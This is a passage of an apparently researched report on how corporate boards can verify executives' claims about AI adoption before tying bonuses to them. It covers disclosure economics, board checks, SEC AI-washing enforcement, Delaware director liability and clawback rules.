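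Suppose better advice is worth $100,000 to the chief executive, sharing information raises the chance that a fully independent board takes over the decision by 25 percentage points, and losing control would cost the chief executive the equivalent of $1 million, net of the consolation. Telling that board the truth then has an expected cost of $250,000 and a benefit of $100,000, so the chief executive says nothing. If the board's independence is 0.4, where 1 is fully independent, the expected cost equals the benefit, and the chief executive would tell any less independent board everything.

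Directors can be stricter with a chief executive if they can find things out for themselves. Adams and Ferreira find that when the chief executive withholds information from a fully independent board, such a board is the best choice only if it has a good enough chance of learning the facts some other way. Otherwise, shareholders may do better with a friendlier board.

A chief executive whose AI agents are failing in the back office might get useful advice by telling the board early, if a director has seen the same problem elsewhere, but might also lose the bonus. *C-suite weighs in on board effectiveness* (Society for Corporate Governance, 2026) reports a survey of executives by PwC and The Conference Board in which 32% said management could help the board by being more open about key risks or internal problems, the most common answer. This fits the idea that executives hold back bad news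 to protect their pay, though they may have had other reasons.

Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting the advising and monitoring roles, as countries such as Germany do with separate management and supervisory boards. An American board could do something similar by having one group of directors advise on AI projects while the compensation committee judges the bonus. The split helps only if the advisers don't tell the committee everything executives admit to them, and most boards are small enough that they probably will.

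### When silence is bad news

Two papers from 1981 suggest that executives can't gain much by keeping quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples who may be vague but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the label gives no number, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Every seller with at least one apple therefore does best by giving the exact number.

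A board can assume that management's reports present the most favorable picture the facts allow. "More than 60% of staff use AI" then means slightly more than 60%, and a report that omits last year's error rate probably means that errors rose. This reasoning holds only if the board can check what management does say and knows that management has the missing figure, and if publishing that figure would not harm management in any other way.

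Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result, then considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that every other fact is no better than the worst one shown. The same applies to board papers, because directors have little time to read them.

Suppose a company brings AI into 20 departments and it doesn't affect costs in any of them, but costs still vary by about 5% from year to year for other reasons. If management presents the five departments with the best results, directors will see that costs fell by about 6% on average. Those figures will be correct, but costs in the other fifteen departments will have risen by about 2% on average. Directors can avoid this by choosing the five departments themselves before anyone knows the results.

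Real people are less suspicious than Grossman's buyers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which some players held private information and could reveal it or keep quiet. They revealed good news but withheld bad news, although Grossman's reasoning implies they should have revealed both. Many of the other players, who had to guess the information, were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A compensation committee judges an AI goal once a year and may never learn whether it judged correctly.

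The two theories differ on silence because they rest on different assumptions about what the board or buyer knows. Adams and Ferreira point out that directors often don't know what information they need, so they can't penalise a chief executive for withholding it. Grossman's buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples, so the buyer can treat silence as a bad sign. A board can put itself in the buyer's position by agreeing with management at the start of the year which figures it will receive, including those that might look bad. It still relies on the chief executive to volunteer problems that nobody thought to list.

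For figures on the list, a practical rule follows:

- If management drops a metric, assume it got worse until management produces the number.
- If management changes a metric, assume the change explains the whole improvement until management recalculates it.

The assumption will sometimes be wrong. A company may stop reporting a number because it retired the software that produced it, and Salesforce may have had a harmless reason for giving no new figure for Agentforce's recurring revenue. But management can easily correct the assumption by supplying the figure. If management says nobody collected the data, directors should ask when collection stopped and who decided to stop it.

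### Asking for the definition, the denominator and the failures

For any percentage, a director can ask what the company counted, out of what total, and how many of the counted cases went wrong. The answers would have revealed that Presto's non-intervention rate ignored the off-site workers, and they would show an insurer's board that a 70% rate covers only eligible claims.

An executive can evade the questions by answering slightly different ones, as Nate's founder allegedly did when an investor asked about failures. Directors are safer asking for counts from a particular month, such as how many orders arrived in October, how many of them a person worked on, and how many customers complained. To lie, an executive would have to invent a number that someone could later check.

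Directors can ask management for the ten worst AI errors of the quarter, what each one cost, and how the company found out. Managers who run a system seriously will usually have such a list, and if they can't name any errors, they probably aren't looking for them. Management can still list ten mild errors and leave out an embarrassing one, so it helps to ask the customer complaints team for its own list and compare the two.

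Directors can also get help from AI. PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026) reports that 99% of the executives surveyed thought boards should use AI for oversight. An AI model can compare this year's board paper with last year's and point out that "handled by AI" has become "handled with AI", a change a director could easily miss. Because it works only from what management wrote, it can't tell whether the numbers are true. Board papers are confidential, so directors should use a system the company has approved for them.

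### Asking for last year's definition

A director can check whether a reported gain comes from a changed definition by asking for this year's figure under last year's definition. Suppose a company reports that its automation rate has risen from 40% to 58%, and mentions that it has "refined" the method. If this year's rate under the old definition is 43%, only 3 of the 18 points come from any change in the work. The recalculation takes an analyst perhaps a day if the company still has the records.

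Management may say that the old data no longer exist. That can be true, especially if the company has replaced its software. Whenever the method changes, the board should therefore ask for the old and new versions to run side by side for a few months.

Staff can also change how they apply a definition without changing its wording, for instance by starting to ignore quick approvals. To detect this, the company can set aside 100 claims this year with a record of how staff classified each one. Next year, people who haven't seen the old labels classify the same 100 claims again. If the number labelled "automated" has risen from 40 to 55, staff are applying the definition more generously, because the claims haven't changed. Someone outside the executive's department has to keep the old labels so that staff can't copy them.

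### Watching the system handle cases the director picks

A demonstration shows what a system can do under favorable conditions with cases that management chose. Directors learn more if they choose the cases. At an insurer, for example, they can ask for a list of last week's claims, pick ten by number, and watch the system process copies of them.

Ten cases are enough to expose a large exaggeration. If the system settles 95% of claims correctly, three or more failures in ten would occur only about once in a hundred tries. If it settles 70% correctly, ten successes in a row would occur about 3% of the time. But ten cases can't distinguish a system that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time, since the first will get all ten right in 60% of such tests and the second in 90%. Telling them apart takes a sample of hundreds, of the kind an outside checker would draw.

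Directors who watch the system work can also see what a percentage leaves out, such as how long it takes, what reply the customer gets and whether it detects a missing document. A director who has made an insurance claim is well qualified to judge the reply.

The most obvious way to cheat on the test is to have a person secretly do the AI's work, as prosecutors say Nate did with investors' orders. Engineers can also stand by to fix problems, and the system may have stored the answers to claims it processed last week. Directors can make cheating harder by giving little notice, changing a detail in each case (a different address, a larger sum), and asking afterwards for the log and the names of everyone on shift. They should also include a few claims that the system ought to refuse, because an AI agent that pays every claim would pass a test containing only valid ones.

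### Having a second team argue the opposite

An executive's staff know which comparison makes the AI project look best, but other employees can often find the least flattering one. The board can give the same data to a small group from finance or internal audit two weeks before the meeting and ask them for the strongest honest case that AI made no difference.

In the example of the 20 departments, management shows five where costs fell by about 6%. The opposing team would show five where costs rose by about 6%. Directors who see both slides can work out that the average is close to zero, even if they don't understand the software. The opposing team may also raise explanations that management left out, such as a fall in the number of difficult cases or a rise in contractors' hours.

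Milgrom names courtroom battles and regulatory decisions among the situations his model could describe, and asks how well such adversarial systems inform the person who decides. They work best when each side has the facts and an interest in winning. A team of finance staff who report to the chief executive may have neither, and may raise only minor objections. The team should therefore answer to the audit committee for this task, and its members' bonuses should not depend on the AI goal. It also needs direct access to the data, because it can't tell from a spreadsheet prepared by management whether a department is missing.

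Directors may also be swayed by the better speaker. The same worry arises in experiments where two AI systems debate before a human judge. Having each side submit a two-page written case reduces that advantage. If the sides disagree about a fact, such as how many contractors the department used, the board can have someone look it up.

### Meeting staff without the executives

Employees who work with an AI system know whether it works. Staff at Wells Fargo knew about the false accounts, and staff at Commonwealth Bank knew that calls were rising while management said they were falling. Directors can visit a call centre or a claims office and talk to a few employees without their managers present.

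Directors can learn more by asking employees concrete questions than by asking whether they like the new tool. A director could ask what an employee did yesterday that the system was supposed to do, what happens when the system gets something wrong, and whether anyone uses the AI mainly to reach a target. The answers can reveal unrecorded corrections, overtime and pointless queries that usage figures don't show.

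Directors can often learn of a common problem by talking to a few employees. If 30% of the staff know about it, there is an 88% chance that at least one of six randomly chosen employees does. If only half of those who know would tell a director, the chance of hearing about it falls to 62%.

Managers can skew what directors hear on a visit by choosing enthusiastic staff or telling people what to say, so directors should pick names from the payroll themselves. Employees may keep quiet for fear that a manager will find out who talked. Speaking to a dozen people and never quoting any of them to management gives each person some protection. Staff who expect AI to take their jobs have a motive to criticise it, so directors should ask for examples that someone can check.

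Adams and Ferreira's theory suggests that a chief executive who thinks the directors are looking for trouble may tell them less. A board can reduce this risk by announcing that it visits every department every year, so that a visit doesn't signal distrust.

### Employees who come forward

Some employees will report a false number without waiting for a director to visit. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, the media and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. No single group exposed most of them, and auditors and the SEC, whose job was to watch the accounts, each exposed fewer than employees who came across the problem in their ordinary work.

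Of the employee whistleblowers the researchers could identify, 82% had lost their job, left under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Money seemed to encourage reporting. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some employees elsewhere know of fraud and don't report it.

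These frauds became public, but a board would prefer to learn of problems before that happens. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records from a company that runs internal reporting hotlines for many employers. Companies whose employees made more reports later faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. A busy hotline therefore seems to mean that staff trust it and that managers learn of problems while they are still small. The study can't rule out that better-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less. Even so, a lack of reports about a company's AI figures is weak evidence that the figures are accurate.

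Employees who would recognise a forged invoice as misconduct may not realise that an inflated AI figure is worth reporting. Someone told to relabel corrected claims as "automated", or to switch on 300 idle AI agents in December, may just think the instruction is silly. The audit committee can list such examples in the hotline's instructions and have reports about bonus metrics sent directly to it, rather than to executives whose pay depends on those metrics. The hotline will still miss problems that staff regard as normal, and a few reports will come from people with a grudge. If a report gives a specific instruction and a date, the committee can check the logs for it.

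## What does the law require of the company and its directors?

No American rule requires a compensation committee to verify an AI metric before it pays a bonus based on it. The law matters once the company publishes the figure, because investors may rely on it, or if shareholders sue the directors for failing to supervise management properly.

### Publishing the number

In January 2020 the SEC issued guidance on key performance indicators, the figures companies use to describe their business beyond standard accounting numbers. It covers the part of the annual and quarterly reports where management explains the results. WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) gives examples including active users, total customers and staff turnover. A count of AI users or an automation rate is the same kind of figure, though AI metrics aren't among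 the examples.

A company that publishes such a figure should usually:

- define it clearly and say how the company calculates it
- say why it is useful to investors and how management uses it
- disclose any estimates or assumptions without which it would mislead
- explain any change in the calculation, the reasons for it and its effect, and perhaps recalculate earlier figures
- keep effective controls over how staff produce it

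The SEC expects the audit committee to oversee the metrics a company reports to investors. An insurer that told investors "AI settles 70% of claims" would have to add that the rate covers only eligible claims and includes some that employees worked on. If it then reclassified storm damage as ineligible and the rate rose seven points as a result, it would have to explain that too. Salesforce did roughly what the SEC asks when it changed how it counts work units and recalculated an earlier quarter's figure to match.

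The guidance does not cover figures that management shows only to directors, and it does not directly cover the proxy statement, where companies describe bonus goals. However, the metrics it does cover usually appear in incentive plans too (Mondaq, 2020). A company that publishes only "Exceeded Goal" has not disclosed a metric that it would need to define.

The guidance appears to be still in force in December 2026, since there is no sign that the SEC has withdrawn it. But the SEC is reviewing Regulation S-K, the disclosure rules that the guidance interprets, and took comments until 13 April, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*. The separate proposal to shorten pay disclosure is not final either, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to prepare their 2027 proxy statements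 under the current rules. Changes to these rules will not remove the ban on misleading investors, which comes from acts of Congress.

### The SEC's AI-washing cases

AI washing means making false or exaggerated public claims about a company's use of AI. The SEC brought its first cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia said its AI could spot companies and trends before they took off. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC found the claims were false or misleading and that neither firm had adequate procedures to prevent them. Cases against technology companies and their executives followed, including cases over the automation rates claimed at Presto and Nate.

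| Case | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Advertised AI-driven investing it did not have | Settled for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | Advertised AI-driven forecasts it did not have | Settled for $175,000 |
| Kubient, September 2024 | Chief executive invented test results for an AI product | Chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
| iLearningEngines, April 2026 | Executives of an AI education company invented most of its revenue | Former chief executive and finance chief indicted on 10 counts |
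| Texas trading scheme, May 2026 | A man raised about $12.3 million, partly by promising AI trading bots, and spent at least $6.2 million of it on himself | SEC suit filed |
| GenesisAI, August 2026 | Start-up claimed up to 25 "partnerships" and a waiting list that did not exist | Founder agreed to a $50,000 penalty and to repay $50,000 plus interest |

Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the Texas case, and Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the iLearningEngines charges. Prosecutors allege that iLearningEngines fabricated at least 90% of its $421 million in revenue, according to Information Age.

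The newest cases are less about AI than the older ones. At iLearningEngines and GenesisAI, the alleged lies were about revenue and customers, and "AI" was mostly what made the shares attractive. No case in the table involved a company's use of AI in its own operations, or an executive's bonus, so directors can learn little from them about how the SEC would treat an inflated internal figure.

In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the SEC accused the company and its founder only of negligence. It alleged that they raised more than $5.3 million from more than 4,000 investors and should have known that their projections had no reasonable basis. The SEC used a provision on the sale of securities that doesn't require proof of a deliberate lie, so an executive who honestly repeats a department head's inflated automation rate while the company is selling shares could face the same charge.

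The odds of an SEC case have probably fallen. The agency filed 583 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024 and 348 in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). But its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that SEC lawyers are also looking for companies that do not properly disclose their own use of AI.

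### An audit committee chair who heard a warning

The Kubient case matters most to directors because the SEC also charged the chair of the audit committee, Grainne Coen. Kubient sold software called KAI, which it said used AI to detect fake views of online advertisements. Shortly before it went public in 2020, the company recorded $1.3 million in revenue, about 95% of its total at the time, for testing KAI on two customers' data. The customers had never supplied any data. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024) describes what allegedly happened next.

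On 22 December 2020, the day Kubient launched a second share sale, an employee who had helped develop KAI opened the test folders and found other customers' data in them. The employee told Coen, raised the possibility of fraud and said the company might have to restate its earnings. Coen replied that "we could all get fired" and discussed the matter with the chief executive, the finance chief and the company's outside lawyers. The chief executive then asked the customers whether they wanted a new test, and they wrote back that they were very satisfied.

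Replies from these customers were weaker evidence than a customer's reply normally is, because the person under suspicion had asked the question and the customers had sold Kubient data for about the same sum as they paid for the tests. The audit committee met on 7 January 2021 to discuss the problem. Coen had invited the outside auditor to all its other meetings since at least May 2020, but not to this one, which was also the only meeting in that period without minutes.

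These are allegations, and the SEC was still pursuing the case in July 2026. That month the finance chief accepted a $30,000 penalty and a three-year ban from serving as an officer or director, without admitting the allegations, according to the SEC's *Joshua A. Weiss* (2026). The company had designated Coen as its audit committee's financial expert, so a lack of financial knowledge was probably not the problem. The law firm Fenwick concludes that directors who know of a serious report must make sure the company responds properly and should not keep relevant information from the auditor.

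### When shareholders sue

Shareholders can also sue if a false statement has inflated the price they paid. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026), written with Stanford Law School, counted 15 AI-related class actions among the 121 filed in that period and put them on pace to nearly double their 2025 total. Half-yearly counts vary widely, however. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* counted 12 AI-related cases in the first half of 2025 and only four in the second, so the first-half count rose from 12 to 15 between 2025 and 2026.

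The AI cases made up about an eighth of the filings but nearly three-quarters of the alleged losses, according to *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (Randall, 2026). In Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026), Stanford's Joseph Grundfest attributes this to a few very large cases.

To win a securities fraud suit, shareholders must show that a statement was false or misleading on a point that mattered, that the speaker knew this or was reckless, and that the shareholders lost money when the truth came out. Courts dismiss suits over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because no sensible investor relies on it. Courts might treat an insurer's statements about AI adoption the same way.

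| Statement | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "We are a leader in AI." | Puffery |
| "We believe AI has improved our service." | An opinion, which can mislead if management left out internal results that undercut it |
| "We expect AI to settle 70% of claims by 2028." | A forecast, generally protected if specific warnings came with it |
| "AI settled 70% of our claims last year." | A factual claim that shareholders can try to prove false |

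The treatment of opinions comes from the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, and the protection for forecasts comes from a 1995 act of Congress. A case against the online lender Upstart illustrates the distinction. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio dismissed shareholders' claims over the company's general praise for its AI model, but let them pursue claims over more specific statements about how the model performed against traditional credit scores and adapted to the economy. Upstart also faces a more recent class action in California, according to Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits*.

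In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission, only over an omission that makes something the company did say misleading. A company that never publishes an automation rate therefore faces little risk of this kind of suit, even if the rate its directors see is badly wrong.

Shareholders struggle to challenge even a false figure in court, because they must set out detailed evidence before they can demand the company's documents. Shares in the health technology company Tempus AI fell about 19% in May 2025 after a short seller questioned its AI capabilities and contract figures. The lead plaintiff dropped the resulting suit that October for lack of sufficient evidence. Directors can infer little from a dismissal about whether a company's figures were true. Miller & Chevalier (2026), lawyers for the former chief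 executive of iLearningEngines, announced on 27 March that a court had dismissed a suit over the company's revenue. Three weeks later, prosecutors unsealed the indictment over iLearningEngines' revenue.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what directors owe the company. If directors approve a bonus based on a false AI adoption figure, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf, but the shareholders will rarely win. Judges don't second-guess a business decision that independent directors made in good faith and on reasonable information. Most companies also use a Delaware provision, section 102(b)(7), that frees directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so shareholders have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

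The Disney case shows how much room the law leaves directors. Disney's president, Michael Ovitz, left in 1996 after 14 months and received severance worth about $130 million. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors had not breached their duties, although it said that a better process would have given every member of the compensation committee a spreadsheet of what Ovitz could receive under each outcome.

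Shareholders can also argue that directors failed to oversee the company. This is known as a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 case in which the judge called it perhaps the hardest claim in corporate law to win. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders must show that directors either made no attempt to set up a reporting system or consciously ignored the one they set up, not just that the system worked badly.

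Some claims against directors have survived early attempts to dismiss them. In 2015, three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The company's board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. A federal court also refused to dismiss claims against Wells Fargo's directors, who allegedly ignored repeated warnings about false accounts. That case settled for $240 million, which insurers paid.

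In both cases the company was accused of breaking laws central to its business. By contrast, a Delaware court in 2009 dismissed most of a suit that blamed Citigroup's directors for missing the risks of subprime mortgages, because it did not treat a failure to foresee business losses as a failure of oversight. If an inflated automation rate costs a company only an undeserved bonus, the case looks much more like Citigroup's. That changes if the false rate appears in the company's filings, or if the software it describes breaks consumer law, because the company may then be acting illegally. *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Akerman, notes that no final Delaware decision has yet applied *Caremark* to AI governance.

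### Relying on officers and experts

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers and employees. It also protects good-faith reliance on outside advisers if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's expertise and the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. A compensation committee can therefore rely in good faith on an automation rate that management reports, even though management benefits from the reported rate.

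The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had no study to support the price. The court said the law protects good-faith reliance but not "blind" reliance. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an earlier round of the Disney litigation, the court listed ways for shareholders to defeat a defence based on an expert's advice, such as showing that the directors didn't actually rely on the expert, that the subject lay outside the expert's competence, or that the directors were at fault for choosing the expert carelessly.

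A pay consultant's approval of an AI goal may therefore give directors little protection in a dispute over whether the company reached the goal, since that is not a question about pay.

### What a documented check adds

Suppose an insurer's committee pays a bonus based on a reported AI adoption rate of 70%, and the true rate is 34%. If nobody had warned the directors, they would probably owe nothing, whether or not they had commissioned a check. Fear of liability is therefore a weak reason to pay for a check.

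How a committee responds matters when there was a warning, such as an employee's report that staff were relabelling claims. If the committee had the audit committee choose a firm, gave that firm the complaint, and recorded the firm's findings and the members' own questions in the minutes, it can show that it took the warning seriously. It would have a harder time if it asked the executive and accepted the answer, though shareholders would still have to prove bad faith. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect minutes and board papers before they sue. In the Blue Bell case, minutes that barely mentioned food safety helped the shareholders.

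A check helps even more if the company sells shares. Directors are liable for false statements in the offering documents unless they made a reasonable investigation and had good reason to believe the statements. For a passage that an expert has formally agreed to stand behind, they need only show that they had no reason to doubt it. An automation rate with a published reasonable-assurance opinion might qualify, but a rate from management's dashboard would not.

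The same work gives shareholders a more accurate figure and may save them from paying for results that never happened. But a check can also hurt the directors who commissioned it. If the firm reports 34% and the committee pays for 70% anyway, the directors can no longer say they didn't know. Some lawyers may advise against putting the question in writing. For a minor bonus goal, that advice might lower the directors' legal risk, but shareholders would still be paying for a figure nobody had checked.

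### How British law differs

British directors cannot rely on a clause like Delaware's, because the Companies Act 2006 voids any provision that excuses them in advance from liability for negligence. The act has no equivalent of section 141(e) either, so a court would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the executive's figure. Shareholders rarely bring such claims, partly because they need a court's permission to continue one on the company's behalf.

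For AI metrics, the larger difference between British and American law is in auditing. British rules introduced in 2013 require auditors to examine part of a listed company's pay report, including the bonus targets and the results against them. American auditors have no such duty for an AI scorecard in a proxy statement. British auditors still decide how deeply to test a figure such as an automation rate, and may only confirm that the report matches the company's records.

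The UK Corporate Governance Code also asks boards to declare, for financial years beginning in 2026 or later, whether their material controls worked, including those over reporting. A company can decline if it explains why, and each board decides which controls are material. A board that bases 20% of a bonus on an AI figure would struggle to argue that the controls over that figure aren't material.

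## How should pay be set when a claim cannot be fully checked?

Shareholders can rarely recover a bonus in court after directors pay it based on a false AI figure, so their protection depends mostly on how the committee writes the award. Its terms determine what an executive gains from a false figure, what the executive loses if someone exposes it, and what an honest mistake costs the company.

### When lying pays

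Suppose the insurer's committee offers the chief executive up to $2 million for automation. The award pays nothing up to an automation rate of 50%, then rises in a straight line to $2 million at 70%. The chief executive reports 70%, but an independent check would find 34%, so an honest report would earn nothing.

Let p be the chance that a check exposes the false figure, G the pay the figure wins, and F any other pay the executive loses when caught. On average, lying earns

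(1 − p) × G − p × F

This falls to zero or below when

p ≥ G / (G + F)

If an executive caught lying only has to repay the award, lying is profitable on average unless exposure is certain, because being caught leaves the executive no worse off than reporting honestly. With a $2 million award and a 90% chance of exposure, the average gain is $200,000. If the executive would also lose $6 million of other pay, such as shares promised but not yet handed over, the average gain falls to zero at a 25% chance of exposure.

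| Pay won by the false figure | Other pay lost if caught | Lowest chance of exposure that deters |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | None | 100% |
| $2 million | $1 million | 67% |
| $2 million | $6 million | 25% |
| $500,000 | $6 million | 8% |

The formula assumes the executive knows the true rate and cares only about average pay. Most people would also fear for their job and reputation, so a lower chance of being checked might deter them. Other assumptions in the formula make 25% too low. If a check catches a false figure only four times in five, the committee has to check 31% of the time. The committee would also need strong evidence that the executive knew the figure was false before it took away $6 million. Even if every check caught a false figure, the committee would have to check 40% of the time if it found that evidence in only half the cases and recovered only the award in the rest.

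The calculation also assumes that 70% is false under the award's terms. The insurer's 70% was correct under management's definition, which left out difficult claims and ignored employees' corrections. If the award used that definition, the executive would not have lied, and the committee would have no grounds to take back any pay.

### Which reports to check

Economists call this problem costly state verification. One party knows the facts, and the other can learn them only by paying for a check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) uses it to explain why closely held firms borrow at a fixed repayment rather than one that varies with profit. If the repayment fell whenever the owner reported a bad year, the owner would report a bad year every time. A contract can prevent this by fixing the repayment and allowing a lower one only after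 a check. Ordinary debt works roughly this way, with bankruptcy as the check.

A board that pays executives for AI adoption needs to check good news, because executives gain from reporting it, just as a lender needs to check bad news that a borrower gains from reporting. The insurer's committee can accept any report below 50% without a check, since such a report earns the executive nothing, but it should not let pay rise with a figure that nobody will ever test.

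Checking 200 claims would cost the insurer about $20,000, or 1% of the maximum award, so the committee can afford to check every year in which the executive claims any money. Random checks make more sense when many people have AI goals. If 40 regional managers each had an AI goal, checking them all would cost $800,000, while checking ten at random would cost $200,000 and give each manager a 25% chance of being checked. Townsend also found that random checks can deter lying at a lower cost than a fixed rule about when to check.

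If random checks work, nearly every figure checked will be honest, and directors may start to wonder why they are paying for the checks. An executive who expects the checks to lapse has a reason to lie. The audit committee can reduce this risk by approving the budget several years ahead and letting someone outside management draw the names.

### Terms that make a doubtful figure safer

A committee can use several terms at once, since each protects against a different problem.

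| Term in the award | What it protects against | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight | Large overpayments, whatever the cause | Gives the executive little reason to do the work |
| Outcome metric, such as cost per settled claim | Activity that achieves nothing | Other causes can move the result |
| Definition frozen for the award period | Redefinition | The business may really change |
| Financial condition that the company must also meet | AI that costs more than it saves | A bad year unrelated to AI can cancel the award |
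| Payment after verification | Paying for a figure that later shrinks | Some problems take years to appear |
| Deferral over several years | Problems that appear late | Executives value late pay less |
| Committee discretion to cut | Gaming that nobody foresaw | Directors may be reluctant to use it |

The committee can choose a weight by estimating what success would be worth. If the insurer really automated 70% of all its claims, AI would settle about 48,000 claims a year beyond those its older software handles. At 20 minutes of an employee's time per claim and $50 an hour, that would save $800,000 a year before the cost of the AI. A $2 million award would equal two and a half years of those savings. Faster service might also bring in more customers, but the committee should estimate that gain before it offers so much. A $200,000 award would be easier to justify. With $6 million of other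 pay at risk, a 3% chance of exposure would then deter lying.

A financial condition could require that the total cost per settled claim, including contractors, software and refunds, not rise. An executive who met the automation target by moving work to contractors would then risk losing the award. With a strict cutoff, however, an executive whose costs were a few cents over the limit in December could save the whole award by postponing some maintenance. The committee can weaken that incentive by cutting the award gradually, for example by a tenth for every 1% that costs rise.

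Even the definition of profit is hard to freeze perfectly. *Descriptive and Informational Properties of Accounting Numbers in Compensation Contracts* (Jang, Urcan and Yoon, 2019) documents 26 types of adjustment to accounting figures in S&P 500 companies' pay plans between 2006 and 2017. The adjusted figures weren't systematically higher than the standard ones, so companies probably make many adjustments for good reasons. A committee can list the permitted changes in advance, such as acquisitions or a replacement of the claims system, and require management to recalculate the target whenever it uses one.

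Boards often have too little time to verify results before bonuses are due. American companies usually pay annual bonuses by mid-March, partly for tax reasons, so customers have little time to reopen December's claims before the payout. If the insurer ends the measurement year for the AI goal in September, it has about five months to wait for reopened claims and finish the check.

Deferring the AI award gives people more time to expose a false claim and lets the company cancel money it has not yet paid. It adds no penalty by itself, because an executive who is caught loses only the money gained by lying. If employees, customers or auditors have a 10% chance of exposing a false figure each year, they have a 27% chance over three years. That chance is enough to deter the insurer's chief executive without any scheduled check, provided the $6 million is still unpaid when the lie is exposed.

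Deferring payment for three years is also easier than setting a three-year AI goal. Kaplan told Corporate Board Member that it's already hard to set multi-year goals for revenue or profit, and that AI makes it harder to predict what a business will look like in several years. A committee can measure one year's result and hold back part of the payment without predicting that far ahead.

Discretion to cut an award is useful when a number is accurate but the committee doubts its value, for instance because the software split claims in two. But committees rarely judged ESG goals harshly, so they may not use this discretion. One remedy is for any part of the award without independent evidence to lapse unless the committee votes to pay it and records why.

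### What the American clawback rule covers

A clawback makes executives return pay they have already received. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) set out Rule 10D-1, which requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have a clawback policy. The exchanges' versions of the rule took effect in October 2023, and companies had until 1 December that year to adopt a policy, according to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation final rule adopted*.

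The rule applies when a company must restate its accounts because of a material error. The company must then recalculate executives' incentive pay for the three financial years before the restatement and recover whatever they would not have earned on the correct figures. Executives must repay even if they did nothing wrong, and the company may not compensate them for the loss. The SEC explained that Congress meant the law "not to punish wrongdoing" but to return money that belongs to shareholders. F is therefore zero in the deterrence formula, so the rule on its own does little to discourage a deliberate lie.

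The rule covers pay that depends at least partly on a financial reporting measure, such as revenue, profit, the share price or a ratio that uses accounting figures, like cost per employee. It does not cover awards that depend only on operational measures, such as opening a set number of stores or increasing market share. It therefore does not cover an award for an automation rate or a number of AI agents.

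The SEC gives the example of a mixed award that depends 60% on revenue and 40% on the number of new stores. If the insurer's bonus were split the same way between revenue and automation, it would have to recover any excess in the revenue part after restating its revenue. But if only the automation rate was false, there would be no restatement, and the rule would not require the insurer to recover anything.

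A financial condition can bring an AI award under the rule. If the insurer pays the award only when operating profit passes a threshold, the award depends partly on a financial reporting measure. If a restatement later shows that profit fell short, the company would have to recover the AI award too. An error in the automation rate alone would still not trigger recovery under the rule.

The SEC worried that gaps in its clawback rule, Rule 10D-1, might encourage companies to move pay into categories the rule doesn't cover. Pay tied to operational AI goals is one such category, though there is no evidence that companies adopted these goals for that reason. SEC proposals from November 2026 would change how companies disclose clawbacks, but Rule 10D-1 itself isn't on the list of rules to amend.

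Companies may adopt broader clawback policies. A board that pays for AI adoption could require executives to return any pay based on a figure that was wrong under the award's written definition, even if the accounts don't change. It could also cancel the unpaid shares of an executive who knew the figure was false. The audit committee should decide whether the figure was wrong, so that management does not decide whether to return its own pay.

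### What companies did after adopting clawbacks

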